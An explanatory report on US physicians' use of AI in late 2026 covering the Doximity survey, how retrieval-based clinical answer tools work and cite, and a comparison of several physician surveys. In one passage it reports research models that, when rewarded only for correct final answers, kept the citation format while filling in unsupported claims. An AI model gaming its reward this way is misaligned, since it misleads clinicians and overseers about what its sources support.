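# AI in physicians' daily work: the November 2026 survey and the evidence around it

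## The AI tools physicians use and how they produce an answer

Physicians in the United States use artificial intelligence (AI) mainly to look up medical information and write up patient visits. Doximity, a professional network for US physicians, published a survey on 12 November 2026 in which more than half of physicians said they use AI daily (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*). Many search the medical literature with it or use it for clinical decisions, and many worry about its accuracy. "Daily" means at least once a day at work, but surveys differ on whether the percentage covers all physicians or only those who use AI.

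In such surveys, "AI" covers many different tasks. An earlier Doximity report, based on surveys from March 2025 to January 2026, included literature search, note-taking by voice, letters for patients, insurance correspondence and summaries of long records. A physician who uses AI to draft a letter to an insurer and one who asks it which drug to prescribe both count as users, though the risks of these two uses have little in common.

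### The products behind the word

Most of these products use a language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and writes answers to questions or instructions.

Clinical answer tools answer clinicians' medical questions with citations. A leading example is OpenEvidence, released in 2023, which Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) review from a librarian's perspective in *OpenEvidence*. The clinician types a question in ordinary language, including patient details, and receives a summary of the research with a linked reference list. It is free for verified health professionals in the US and Canada because advertising funds it. Wolters Kluwer (2025), publisher of the medical reference work UpToDate, announced a competitor called UpToDate Expert AI in September 2025. Doximity also has a tool of this kind, Doximity Ask, so its surveys come from a company with a product in this market.

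General-purpose models are language models sold for any use, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They also answer medical questions, but their references are less dependable. *Trust, truth and transparency* tested nine chatbots on surgical information. All nine gave references when asked, but only four consistently gave them without being asked, and another four never did.

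An AI scribe listens to a visit and drafts the medical note (vendors also call this "ambient documentation"). Loading Dose AI's *Clinician's AI Tool Guide* (2026) lists Abridge, Dragon Copilot and several others. A scribe works from the conversation instead of the medical literature, but it can still write things that have no basis in the conversation, such as an examination that never took place. Trials have measured how scribes affect physicians' workload.

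Image-reading tools are older. They mark a suspicious spot on a scan, or a growth on the screen during a colonoscopy, but don't produce prose or citations.

Vaidya classifies literature search as clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations for the care of a particular patient. On a strict reading, a search for new papers on a disease meets that definition only if it includes a patient's details, such as age and blood results. OpenEvidence accepts both kinds of search in the same search bar, so a physician who reports using AI "for literature search" may have been reading up on a subject or choosing a treatment.

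### What physicians used before

Physicians asked a colleague, opened a textbook, or searched PubMed, the free index of biomedical papers run by the US National Library of Medicine. PubMed returns a list of papers, which the physician then has to read. UpToDate, founded in 1992 according to a library guide from Quinnipiac University, saves physicians much of that reading. Named experts write an article on each topic, other experts review it, and the physician looks for the paragraph that applies.

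Language models became widely available when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Everyone who opens an UpToDate article on a given day gets the same text, but a language model writes a new answer to each question. Martyniuk and McNeil put one question about cervical screening to OpenEvidence's in-depth mode on 15 April 2026 and again on 13 May. The first answer had 13 references and the second had 23.

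### A treatment question, step by step

Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that clinicians often ask OpenEvidence about treatment and management. An invented example is a question about a 76-year-old man with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to clots and strokes. He needs an anticoagulant, a drug that hinders clotting. He weighs 85 kg, and his kidneys work poorly. His blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, is 3.0 mg/dL. Several anticoagulants leave the body partly through the kidneys, so too high a dose can build up and cause bleeding.

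An AI tool's answer can go wrong at the first step, when the physician types the question. For example, a physician might ask, "Which anticoagulant for a 76-year-old man with atrial fibrillation and severe kidney disease?" without mentioning that the man also has a mechanical heart valve. An answer that recommends apixaban, one of the newer anticoagulants, could be a good answer to the question as typed. But the newer anticoagulants are unsuitable for this patient because of his valve, and the standard choice is warfarin, a much older drug. *OpenEvidence* (Philip and Kurian, 2026), a mostly favourable review, lists among the tool's limits that the accuracy and detail of its answers depend on how clear and specific the question is. UpToDate Expert AI partly addresses this problem. According to Knowledgespeak's *Wolters Kluwer launches UpToDate® Expert AI for clinical decision support*, one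 click shows the assumptions behind an answer, so the physician could notice that "no mechanical valve" was one of them.

Next comes retrieval: the system finds relevant documents and gives them to the language model, so that the answer can rest on them and cite them. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, describe the standard method. The builders split guidelines, papers and textbooks into short passages. Software turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same to the question. It then ranks the passages, typically by cosine similarity,

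$$\text{similarity}(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert},$$

where $q$ is the question's vector and $p$ the passage's. The score reaches 1 when the two point in the same direction. The system adds the top-ranked passages to the question and sends the whole bundle to the language model. OpenEvidence uses retrieval over curated sources, as *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, confirms, though how closely its internals follow this recipe is hard to judge from outside.

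That formula doesn't account for date, country or quality. A passage on anticoagulants for leg clots in kidney patients may score very well and still be the wrong document. A 2014 guideline may score as well as its replacement, unless the builders add a separate filter. The date on the answer doesn't help, because it is only the date when the software wrote the text. Quinnipiac's guide includes anecdotal reports from professors that OpenEvidence missed newer articles and drugs.

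The right answer can depend on the country. The US label for apixaban halves the dose when a patient meets two of three conditions: age 80 or over, weight of 60 kg or less, and creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. This man meets only one, so he gets the full dose. The European label also halves the dose for severe kidney impairment alone, and by the usual formula his kidney function falls in that range, so he would get half the US dose in Europe. Martyniuk and McNeil found that OpenEvidence often assumes a US practitioner unless the question specifies otherwise. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries searched on ten common conditions, and answers to the US-based searches matched management guidelines better than the rest. The study was small and exploratory, and its authors rated the answers themselves.

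Kim and colleagues measured how well retrieval works. Eighteen medical experts checked 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US licensing examination. Only 22% of the 16 top-ranked passages per question were relevant. Together, the 16 passages contained the information for a third of the statements that a correct answer needed.

The language model then writes the answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text before it. Both the retrieved passages and the patterns learned in training make some continuations much more likely, and the finished text does not show which of the two a given sentence came from. The model can misstate a correct source or produce a fabrication, often called a hallucination, which is a statement or citation without basis in any source. Kim and colleagues found that only 41% of the passages that OpenAI's GPT-4o cited were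 relevant, and that it used about half of the relevant passages it had. Its answers were slightly less factual with retrieval than without.

That last result surprised people who expected retrieval to fix the models' errors. The percentages can't be assumed to hold for current products, because the two models in the study, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are old by the standards of late 2026. Two simple repairs, filtering out irrelevant passages and rewording the question before the search, also improved results on harder examination questions. But current products still follow the same order of steps, so a bad passage in the second step leads to a bad sentence in the third.

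Closing UpToDate Expert AI off from the web keeps out bad documents, but the model can still misstate a good one. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* notes that answers built on retrieval can still contain hallucinations. The company's view that closing the tool off eliminates the chance of hallucination, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market*, is therefore too strong.

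### Where the citations come from

An AI tool can produce a citation in two ways. In a well-built retrieval system, each passage keeps its identifier, and the software attaches that identifier to the sentence based on the passage. Without such a system, the model has to generate the reference from its training, as it does any other text.

The second way used to produce citations to papers that did not exist. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026), librarians asked six tools for articles on two topics in August and September 2024. They found no existing source for 81% of ChatGPT's distinct citations, while none of OpenEvidence's citations were made up.

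Newer models cite real papers from unrelated fields, an error that is harder to catch than a non-existent citation. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) gave language models 36 scenarios about rare nerve and muscle diseases and told three of the models to cite PubMed identification numbers from memory. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the three, produced 577 numbers. Of these, 34 did not exist, 455 belonged to papers in unrelated fields, and only 88 belonged to papers on neuromuscular disease. A physician who looks up one of the 455 will find a real paper and may not check whether it is relevant.

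Ahmed and colleagues also gave a model the right source texts as plain passages, without their identifiers, and got no verifiable citations. They conclude that traceable answers require a structured database of facts, like the one they had built. Their result supports a more modest conclusion, that the model needs to be given the identifiers along with the text.

Even a system with retrieval can make claims that its sources do not support. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) examined research models that learn by trial and error. When training rewarded only a correct final answer, the models kept the citation format but filled in claims from memory. In the worst case, 31.8% of claims had no citation or had citations that did not support them.

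### Why a citation is not proof

A citation shows where a claim may come from, but the source may not contain the claim, may be of poor quality, or may not apply to the patient.

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) checked the first two of these on a large scale in *Verified Misguidance*. They put 11,200 questions from 28 online communities, including medical ones, to ten general-purpose models with web search, and compared some 761,000 citations with the cited pages. About 31% of the citations misrepresented the page. About 27% were to an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question, and that share nearly doubled for some models in high-stakes subjects. Models that did better on one measure tended to do worse on the other. OpenAI's GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources only 8% of the time but misrepresented its sources in 42% of citations, while Anthropic's Claude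 Haiku represented its sources faithfully but cited unsuitable ones much more often. Another language model graded the citations, but its grades agreed well with those of human graders on a sample.

Clinical answer tools were not in that study. Their restricted libraries should protect them from the blogs, but less from the distortion. The system that Ahmed and colleagues built is a useful example because every paper it cited was real and in the right field. They checked 200 of its claims against the abstracts of the cited papers and found that the abstract directly supported 53%. For nearly all the rest, the abstract was on the right topic but did not state the claim, though the full paper may have in some cases. Two claims contradicted their source, and one of these gave a figure of 6% instead of 4.2%. Ahmed and colleagues report 99% agreement in their summary, but they count every claim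 that did not contradict its source as supported.

A citation can pass all these checks and still mislead, as it can for the man with atrial fibrillation. A large trial, ARISTOTLE, found fewer strokes and less bleeding with apixaban than with warfarin. An answer that reports this and links to the trial is accurate. But ARISTOTLE excluded patients with creatinine above 2.5 mg/dL, and his is 3.0, so the trial included no patients like him.

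Vendors have started to compete on this. In July 2026, OpenEvidence added a feature that grades the quality of the medical literature it draws on (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). ARISTOTLE, a large randomized trial, would presumably get a high grade and deserve it, but the grade would not help here.

### The physician's check

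Finally, the physician can open the source, find the passage and judge whether it fits the patient. UMass Chan Medical School's library advises OpenEvidence users to verify whenever possible. Linked references make this much quicker. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that tracking down an unlinked reference such as "Wolfe et al., 2016", which matches more than 600 PubMed entries, takes two to five minutes per claim, so checking ten claims would take up a whole appointment.

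Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, makes physicians less likely to check an answer, especially when it is fluent and lists references. A tool that is nearly always right may make this worse, since a physician who has opened fifty links and found nothing wrong has little reason to open the next one. Checking also takes knowledge, because a physician has to remember that kidney function changes the dose, or that trials exclude some people, to think of looking for those details. This is why there is concern about skill loss, a decline in what clinicians can do unaided after relying on a tool.

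## The Doximity survey of November 2026

Physicians share that concern, at least for trainees. Vaidya reports that those in Doximity's November survey worry about AI's possible effect on doctors in training, as well as its accuracy. According to the headline of Doximity's press release, more than half of US physicians use AI daily, "But Few Have Clear Rules For It".

Three more figures come from *Daily AI Use Exposes Hospital Policy Deficit* (Yesil, 2026), a short summary by a physician who founded a health-AI company. In it, 28% of doctors report clear institutional policies on AI, 81% say AI helps them learn new clinical information, and three in four have caught errors in its output. Yesil gives no sample size, survey dates or question wording, so these figures are usable as rough proportions but of little use for close comparison.

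It is unclear whether the percentages cover all physicians or only those who use AI. In Doximity's previous survey, which ended in January 2026, 63% of physicians were using AI in their practice. If 81% of all physicians now learn from AI, the share using it in practice must have risen from 63% to at least 81% in under a year, unless many learn from it only outside their practice. That could have happened, since the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which asked a different question, already put professional use at over 80%. But a simpler explanation is that the 81%, and probably the three in four, are percentages of AI users only.

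### Daily use in the March report

Doximity's previous survey is the best guide to the new one because the company described its method. Its *2026 AI Report*, published in March 2026, covers 3,151 US physicians in 15 specialties. Doximity surveyed its physician members in two waves, in March–April 2025 and from November 2025 to January 2026. Across both waves, 54% of physicians were using AI in their practice and 5% had no interest in it. The share using AI rose from 47% in the first wave to 63% in the second.

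Those percentages include every physician who uses AI at work at all, even one who drafts a single letter with it each month. Doximity also asked the users how often they use it. In the first wave 64% of them said at least daily, and in the second 74%. Daily use among all physicians is the product of the two shares:

$$\text{daily use, all physicians}=\text{share using AI}\times\text{share of users who use it daily}$$

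That gives 47% × 64% = 30% for the first wave and 63% × 74% = 47% for the second. Daily use rose by about 17 percentage points in less than a year. Most of the rise came from new users. If users had kept using AI as often as before, the growth in their number alone would have lifted daily use from 30% to 40%.

Doximity's March press release gave a figure of 37%, which pools the two waves, rather than 30% or 47%. The same multiplication reproduces it, since 54% of all respondents used AI and 69% of those used it daily (54% × 69% = 37%).

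The 37% that Doximity published in March 2026 pooled two survey waves, and most of the physicians it described had answered about a year earlier. Doximity doesn't give the size of each wave, but the other percentages allow a rough estimate. A pooled share of 54% is a little closer to the first wave's 47% than to the second wave's 63%, so about 56% of the respondents belonged to the first wave. That is some 1,770 physicians in spring 2025 and 1,380 the following winter, give or take a couple of hundred because of rounding.

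### How big was the surge?

Vaidya writes that AI use among physicians "surged this year". Whether daily use surged depends on which of the three possible starting points in the March report is used.

| Starting point | Daily use among all physicians | Rise to "more than half" |
|---|---|---|
| First wave, spring 2025 | 30% | More than 20 points |
| Both waves pooled, as published in March 2026 | 37% | More than 13 points |
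| Second wave, winter 2025–26 | 47% | More than 3 points |

Only the last row fits the words "this year". Much of the rise from 37% in the March headline to "more than half" in the November headline, a jump of at least 13 points, had already happened by January.

Errors in some coverage of the March report make the comparison worse. Pennic (2026), in *Doximity Releases 2026 Report on Physician AI Adoption Across 15 Medical Specialties*, wrote that "actual daily usage" had jumped from 47% to 63%, but those are the shares using AI at all. Anyone who took 63% as the starting point for daily use would conclude from the November survey that daily use had probably fallen. EMARKETER's *63% of doctors use AI, but adoption drops with age* gave the correct percentages but attributed them to a survey of 3,151 physicians in January 2026, although fewer than half of them could have answered in the second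 wave.

The mix-up is easy to make because 47% has three meanings in this data. It is the share of physicians who used AI at all in spring 2025, the share who used it daily the following winter (calculated by multiplication), and the share across both waves who said that decision-making about AI at their institution was "still evolving".

The November figure is above half and probably somewhere in the fifties, since a company whose survey found 65% would presumably have written "nearly two-thirds" in its headline. If so, growth has slowed. Daily use rose by about 2 points a month between the two earlier waves, and at that pace it would have passed 60% by the summer of 2026.

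A third Doximity survey is consistent with a slowdown. Hughes (2026) reported in August, in *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains*, that more than 65% of physicians in the company's pay study used AI daily or weekly. In the winter survey, 63% of physicians used AI, and EMARKETER reports that 98% of those users did so at least once a week, which is 62% of all physicians surveyed. The increase from 62% to about 66% is modest, but the comparison is loose because the pay study asked about "clinical or administrative work" and had a different mix of specialties.

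A slowdown wouldn't be surprising. By the winter, 74% of users were already using AI every day, so most of the room for growth was among physicians who didn't use it at all. At that rate of daily use, the share of physicians using AI only had to rise from 63% to 68% for more than half of all physicians to be using it daily.

More than half of family physicians may already have been using AI daily before the November 2026 survey. In the pooled data, some of which dates from spring 2025, 58% of family physicians used AI and 88% of those users did so daily, which comes to 51% of the specialty.

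### Literature search and clinical decisions

Yesil writes that over half of physicians use AI daily "to review medical literature and support clinical decisions". Read literally, this is a much stronger claim than Doximity's headline, which says they use AI daily "in their practice" and names no purpose. It would also imply an abrupt change in behaviour since the second wave of the March report, when literature search was the most common use of AI but only 35% of physicians used AI this way at any frequency. The more likely meaning is that more than half use AI every day for something, and that many of them search the literature with it.

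In the winter figures, 47% of physicians used AI daily and at most 35% ever searched the literature with it. At least 12% of physicians therefore used AI daily but never for literature searches. They may have been using an AI scribe at every visit or drafting letters to insurers with AI.

Vaidya describes the November results as a move beyond administrative tasks and towards everyday decision support, such as searching the literature. The March data partly support this. Literature search rose from 22% of physicians in the first wave to 35% in the second, while voice-based documentation, which includes AI scribes, rose from 20% to 29%. Some of that growth only reflects the larger number of users. Dividing by the share of physicians who used AI corrects for this and shows that, among users, literature search rose from about 47% to 56% and voice-based documentation from about 43% to 46%. But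 search was already slightly ahead of documentation in spring 2025, and the move had begun well before 2026.

"Clinical decisions" is the vaguest part of the November findings. A physician who checks a drug interaction before prescribing has used AI for a decision, and so has one who asks it for a diagnosis and accepts the answer. Doximity asked in the earlier survey which tasks physicians would like AI to do, and the answers suggest where many of them draw the line. Literature search interested 87%, the most of any task. Interpreting medical images or test results interested 58%. Most physicians were open to both, but about three in ten wanted help with finding the evidence and not with reading the scan. (That is the minimum. The real number could be higher if some physicians wanted only the second.)

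### Errors that physicians catch

Accuracy was the leading concern in the March report too. When Doximity asked physicians about barriers and concerns, 71% chose the accuracy and reliability of AI's output. This concern ranked first in every age group and all 15 specialties, and pediatricians chose it most often, at 78%.

The new figure, three in four who have caught an error, is about experience. It sounds alarming, but it reveals very little about how often the tools are wrong. Suppose that a tool makes a noticeable mistake in one answer out of a hundred, and that a physician asks it five questions on each working day. After $n$ answers, the chance of having seen at least one such mistake is

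$$1-0.99^{n}.$$

That chance reaches 75% at about 140 answers, or some 28 working days. On these invented numbers, three in four physicians would have caught an error within six weeks, even though 99% of the tool's answers had no noticeable error. With ten times as many errors, it would take three days, and the survey result is compatible with either error rate.

The percentage can also rise for good reasons. Physicians who use AI more see more answers, and physicians who open the linked sources find more mistakes. The remaining quarter is also hard to interpret. Some may use AI only to reword letters, where a mistake is easy to fix and forget, while others may have read a wrong dose and believed it. A survey can count only the errors that somebody noticed, and most of the errors that reach patients are ones that nobody noticed.

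Yesil argues that without formal rules, individual clinicians become the only safeguard against fabrications and bad data. The three-in-four figure is evidence that they catch some of these errors. Measuring how many they miss requires experiments in which researchers plant the errors themselves.

### Learning from AI, and learning without it

A physician can consistently say that AI helps them learn, as 81% do, and worry about its effect on trainees. Someone with twenty years of practice who reads an AI summary of a new heart drug can compare it with what they know about older drugs, patients who did badly on them, and earlier claims that proved wrong. A resident, a physician in supervised training after medical school, has little to compare it with and may also be asking AI about the very case they were supposed to learn from.

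AI use is common among trainees. More than 61% of the physicians aged 30 and under in the March report were using AI, and in the US most physicians of that age are still in training. Adoption drops with age, as EMARKETER's headline states, but the drop is small before 60: 57% of physicians in their thirties and forties were users, and 55% of those in their fifties. It was clearly lower only from 60 onwards. The age gap may be wider for frequent use. *The uneasy truce between physicians and AI in 2026*, in Becker's ASC Review, reports from the pay study that 73% of physicians in their thirties used AI daily or weekly, compared with 66% of all physicians.

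The 81% is also weaker evidence than it looks. People are poor judges of how much they have learned, especially from clear, fluent text, and anyone who has ever found AI useful could say yes when asked whether it "helps". Finding out whether physicians learned anything would require testing them later without the tool.

### From 8% to 28% with clear policies

In March, Doximity reported that only 8% of physicians had clear policies on AI. Yesil's figure for November is 28%. It would probably be wrong to conclude that the share more than tripled.

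Doximity asked physicians about their institution's process for making decisions on AI, and the 8% said both that the process was clear and that they understood the policies and guidelines. A physician whose hospital had a clear policy, but who didn't know which committee had approved it or why, could reasonably have chosen another answer. In Yesil's summary, the 28% report "clear institutional policies", with no mention of the process or of understanding it, which is a statement more physicians could agree with.

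The dates also differ, because the 8% combines both waves. In the extreme case that nobody in the first wave gave that answer, about 18% of the second wave must have. The rise during 2026 would then be 10 points instead of 20, even with identical questions.

The March report shows how much wording can matter. In that survey, 75% of AI users said that AI had already reduced their administrative burden and improved their job satisfaction. When the same users were asked whether AI can help reduce burnout and increase job satisfaction, only 44% said that it had already made a difference. The second question adds burnout, but the two are about as similar as the two questions on policies. Their answers differ by 31 points, more than the 20-point change from 8% to 28%.

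Some real improvement is still likely, because hospitals have been buying AI tools for their whole staff, and a hospital that does so has a reason to tell its physicians how they may use them. Even so, roughly seven in ten physicians in the November survey had no clear policies, as far as they knew. Some hospitals may have a policy that their physicians never read, which both surveys would count as a failure, and for practical purposes it is one.

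### Who answered

More than 85% of US physicians are members of Doximity, so surveying only members excludes few physicians. But the 3,151 respondents in the March report are well under 1% of the country's physicians, and Doximity gives no response rate. The company states that its respondents are "not population-based" and that the findings may not hold for physicians in general.

Physicians could take part without any experience with AI or Doximity's own tools, but those who like AI may still have been more willing to answer questions about it. Suppose that half of all physicians use AI, and that users are one and a half times as likely as non-users to complete the survey. For every 100 non-users who respond, there will be 150 users, so the survey result will be 60% instead of 50%. A bigger sample wouldn't correct this error.

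The choice of specialties may also have raised the March percentages. The 15 in the March report include family medicine, neurology, cardiology and psychiatry, but the only surgical one is urology. General surgery, orthopedics, obstetrics, anesthesiology and emergency medicine are missing. According to Becker's ASC Review, the pay study found the highest use among nonsurgical specialists, so leaving out most surgeons probably raised the percentages. Leaving out radiology could have lowered them, since radiologists have had image-reading software for years.

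These problems make the estimated level of AI use less reliable than the estimated change between the two waves. If keen users were over-represented to about the same degree both times, the rise from 47% to 63% still reflects a real increase. The rise is also too large to be due to chance, because random variation in samples of this size is two or three points. The comparison with November is less reliable, since it holds only if Doximity again asked the same kinds of physicians the same questions.

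All of this data is also self-reported. Most people can correctly say whether they use AI every day, but self-reports are less reliable about benefits. In the March report, 69% of AI users said that AI had improved patient care and outcomes, but hardly any physician in ordinary practice could measure that. Yesil points out that a survey about adoption can't show that patients do better.

### What Doximity sells

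Doximity earns its money from drug manufacturers, health systems and medical recruiting firms, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Doximity bets big on hospital adoption of enterprise AI*. Physicians get its general AI tool free. In 2025 it bought Pathway, a clinical AI company, and built Pathway's data into what is now Doximity Ask. Doximity also has an AI scribe. Its executives expect hospitals, more than individual physicians, to buy medical AI in future, and they expect the companies with the most accurate and trusted products to win.

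The findings on daily use and benefits suit such a company. Investors can take them as evidence that the market is large, and a hospital can take them as evidence that its physicians already use AI, whether or not it has bought any. If Doximity had a choice between two defensible ways of asking about frequency, it had a reason to prefer the one with the higher result. There is no sign that it distorted the March figures, and it led with the pooled 37% although its data supported 47% for the more recent wave.

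Doximity deserves credit for publishing the findings on rules and errors, which seem to run against its interest, but they could also help its sales. On 9 November, three days before the survey came out, *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* (Landi, 2026) reported that the company sees tighter hospital governance of AI as good for its sales. The number of health systems that had bought its AI suite had risen from 165 to more than 190 in a quarter. A hospital executive who reads that few physicians have clear rules may well conclude that the hospital should approve one tool and restrict the rest, and Doximity would like to supply that tool.

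Fear of errors can also help Doximity sell its products. Fierce Healthcare's *Doximity CEO bullish on winning the AI market in 2026* quotes the chief executive telling investors that AI "can cause clinical harm in up to 22% of real patient cases", a figure he took from a study by Stanford and Harvard researchers. The company was introducing a system in which physicians review its AI's answers. Doximity's *What Is a Medical AI Assistant or Chatbot?* advertises more than 10,000 answers that licensed physicians have reviewed and approved. Most of the errors that physicians catch are probably in other companies' products. Fierce Healthcare's *Most doctors are deep into AI adoption but dissatisfied with employers' approach* describes another survey, in which 45% of physicians named OpenEvidence as a tool they use and 16% named ChatGPT, while Doximity did not make the top five.

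The worry about trainees is much harder to use as a selling point. However carefully physicians review a tool's answers, their review doesn't give residents practice in working out cases alone, and better answers may make that practice rarer. A company that wants physicians to use its product every day gains little by announcing that they fear its effect on the next generation. This is the November finding least influenced by Doximity's interests, although the physicians were reporting a fear that few of them can have had any means of checking.

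## The American Medical Association's survey and why the percentages differ

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians, doesn't sell a clinical answer tool or an AI scribe, so its survey is a useful check on Doximity's. In March 2026, the AMA reported that 81% of physicians use AI professionally. Doximity's figure for the same winter was 63%. About half of the 18-point gap comes from how the AMA added up the answers, and much of the rest probably comes from how it asked the question.

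### The sample and the question

The AMA surveyed 1,692 US physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026. They had practiced for a median of 20 years and spent a median of 35 hours a week on direct patient care. They included surgical specialists, hospital-based specialists and obstetricians, most of whom were missing from Doximity's March report.

It is less clear how the AMA found its respondents, because it states only that taking part was voluntary. Healthcare Innovation's *AMA Survey* (2025) reports that the AMA used its Physician Professional Data file for the previous wave, in autumn 2024. That file covers US physicians whether or not they belong to the AMA, so it is a good list to sample from. If the AMA used it again in 2026, it started with a better list than a single company's membership. But the AMA gives no response rate and doesn't mention weighting, the adjustment that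 makes a sample match the whole profession on traits such as age and specialty.

The main question listed 17 uses of AI and asked physicians which ones they "currently incorporate" into their practice. They could select as many as they liked, or answer that they used none or were uncertain. Fifteen of the uses were already on the list in 2024, and *Opportunities & Tensions*, a set of AMA slides (Lozovatsky, 2025), names them all. They include visit notes, discharge instructions, translation and help with diagnosis, but also surgical simulation, insurance pre-authorization and forecasts of staffing needs. For 2026 the AMA added clinical chatbots for patients and virtual patients for training.

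The question doesn't cover how often physicians use AI. A surgeon who tried a simulation last month and an internist who looks something up after every patient both count as users. Becker's Physician Leadership's *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years* nevertheless reported that more than four in five physicians are "regularly using" AI in their practices. The AMA did ask how often physicians use AI outside work (35% daily, 12% never), but it published no such figure for work, so its 81% can't be used to check what Doximity reports about daily use.

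### 81% or 72%

The AMA has run the survey three times, and its headline figure has meant different things.

| Answer | Summer 2023 | Autumn 2024 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named at least one use | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Uncertain | Not an option | 18% | 9% |
| No use | 62% | 34% | 19% |
| AMA's headline figure | 38% | 66% | 81% |

The 81% is the sum of the 72% of physicians who named a use and the 9% who were uncertain which AI tools their practice offers. The AMA correctly labels this total "any awareness or use" on its chart. In its notes on method, it defines explicit use more strictly, as ticking at least one named item, which gives 72%. In its press release, however, the AMA dropped the chart's label and reported that 81% of physicians "use AI in their practices".

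The 72% figure is the better one to compare with other surveys because it leaves out the 9% of physicians who can't name a single use of AI, and who therefore aren't knowingly asking it about a patient. There is still a case for including them. Hospitals buy software with AI built into it, and a physician may act on its alerts without knowing how it produces them, so some of the 9% are surely users. Lozovatsky shows that this kind of uncertainty was common in 2024, when 42% of physicians were less than certain whether they used AI tools for clinical work, and 54% for administrative work.

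The "uncertain" option also distorts the trend. It didn't exist in 2023, so physicians who weren't sure had to tick a use or say they had none, and most presumably said none. A year later the AMA counted such physicians as users, and those who ticked the new option account for 18 of the 28 points between 38% and 66%. Henry (2025), in *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*, an article on the AMA's site, called the change a 78% jump, but a rise from 38% to 66% is 74%. The share of physicians who named a use grew by 26%.

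The row of named uses also shows that adoption sped up. Named use rose by 10 points between the first two waves and by 24 between the last two, over periods of roughly equal length. The headline figures rose by 28 points and then by 15, which makes growth appear to slow. The faster growth in named use came after autumn 2024, which fits Doximity's finding that use rose by 16 points between spring 2025 and the following winter.

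Even this row isn't perfectly consistent. Some unsure physicians in 2023 may have guessed and ticked a use, which would make the 38% a little too high and the real rise larger than 34 points. The longer list overstates the rise, because a physician whose only use is one of the two new items counts as a user in 2026 but would not have counted before.

The AMA also kept partial questionnaires in 2026, whereas in 2023 and 2024 it used only complete ones. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* notes that physicians no longer had to answer every question. People who finish a long survey about AI are probably keener on AI than people who give up, so this change may have lowered the 2026 figure slightly. The AMA warns that its revisions limit strict comparison between waves, but their effects are small next to the 34-point rise and partly cancel out.

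### More users, with few extra uses each

The AMA also reports that the mean number of uses rose from 1.1 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2026, and presents this as physicians taking up a broader range of applications. This is true of the profession as a whole, but the range each user takes up has barely grown.

The mean covers all respondents, including those who use nothing. This follows from the AMA's other figures. A mean number of uses equals the sum of the shares for each use, and in 2026 the seven most common uses alone add up to 1.79 per respondent. If 2.3 were the mean among the 72% who named a use, the total for all 17 uses could be only 0.72 × 2.3 = 1.66 per respondent, which is less than the seven uses already account for. Dividing by the share of users gives the mean per user:

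$$\frac{1.1}{0.38}\approx 2.9 \quad\text{(2023)}\qquad\qquad \frac{2.3}{0.72}\approx 3.2 \quad\text{(2026)}$$

Physicians who used AI had, on average, about three uses for it in 2023 and slightly more than three in 2026, so nearly all of the doubling comes from new users.

The same sum shows that the longer list made little difference. The seven most common uses account for all but about 0.5 of the mean number of uses per physician, so the other ten average about 5% of physicians each. If the two new items are typical of those ten, they added about 0.1 to the mean. Most physicians who ticked one of them probably ticked something else too, so the new items likely raised the 72% by a point or two at most.

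The most common uses did change. The share of physicians using AI for summaries of medical research and standards of care rose from 6% in 2023 to 13% in 2024 and 39% in 2026, when it was the highest of any use. No other use on the list grew nearly as fast after 2024: chart summaries went from 12% to 28%, discharge instructions and care plans from 20% to 30%, visit notes and billing codes from 21% to 28%, and assistive diagnosis from 12% to 17%.

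This is the AMA's most dependable finding about the trend, because the item kept its wording and the extra items on the list don't directly affect it. Doximity's figure for literature search in the same winter was close, at 35%. Search seems to have overtaken note-writing around the beginning of 2025, although the two surveys' items don't match exactly. Documentation was well ahead of research summaries in the AMA's data for autumn 2024, but literature search was slightly ahead of voice documentation in Doximity's data for spring 2025.

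### Surveys by companies that sell to clinicians

For its *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), Wolters Kluwer, the publisher of UpToDate, commissioned the market research firm Ipsos to survey 203 US doctors from online panels on 11–14 March 2026. Asked "How frequently do you use GenAI at work?", 52% said once a day or more. The share who said never fell from 43% a year earlier to 9%, and the share using it several times a day rose from 10% to 38%. "GenAI" is short for generative AI, which includes language models but leaves out most image-reading software, so the question is narrower in that respect than Doximity's or the AMA's.

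Elation Health sells electronic health record software to primary care practices, and it surveyed only its own customers. Pennic (2026), in *Elation Health Fall 2026 Primary Care AI Survey*, reports that 75% of surveyed clinicians use AI daily. The survey had 163 respondents, but its percentages cover only the 120 who use AI, so 90 clinicians use it daily. If the other 43 used no AI, daily use among all 163 was 90/163 = 55%. Some of the 43 may have left the survey early and could also be daily users, so 55% is a minimum.

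Customers who did not use AI were common the winter before. Elation Health surveyed 280 primary care clinicians on its platform, mostly in February 2026. *Elation Survey Reveals 8 out of 10 Primary Care Physicians Are Concerned* reports that only a little over 65% of them used AI tools.

Elation's survey is weaker evidence for growth in daily AI use than for its current level. Pennic puts daily use at 45% in May 2025 but warns that the survey now covers more categories of AI. In July 2025, Elation Health's *Elation Survey Finds Nearly 40% of Primary Care Physicians Use AI-powered Tools* reported that 39.3% of 291 physicians used AI daily for one task, clinical documentation. A physician who used AI every day to look up drugs but never for notes would count in the 75% but not in the 39.3%.

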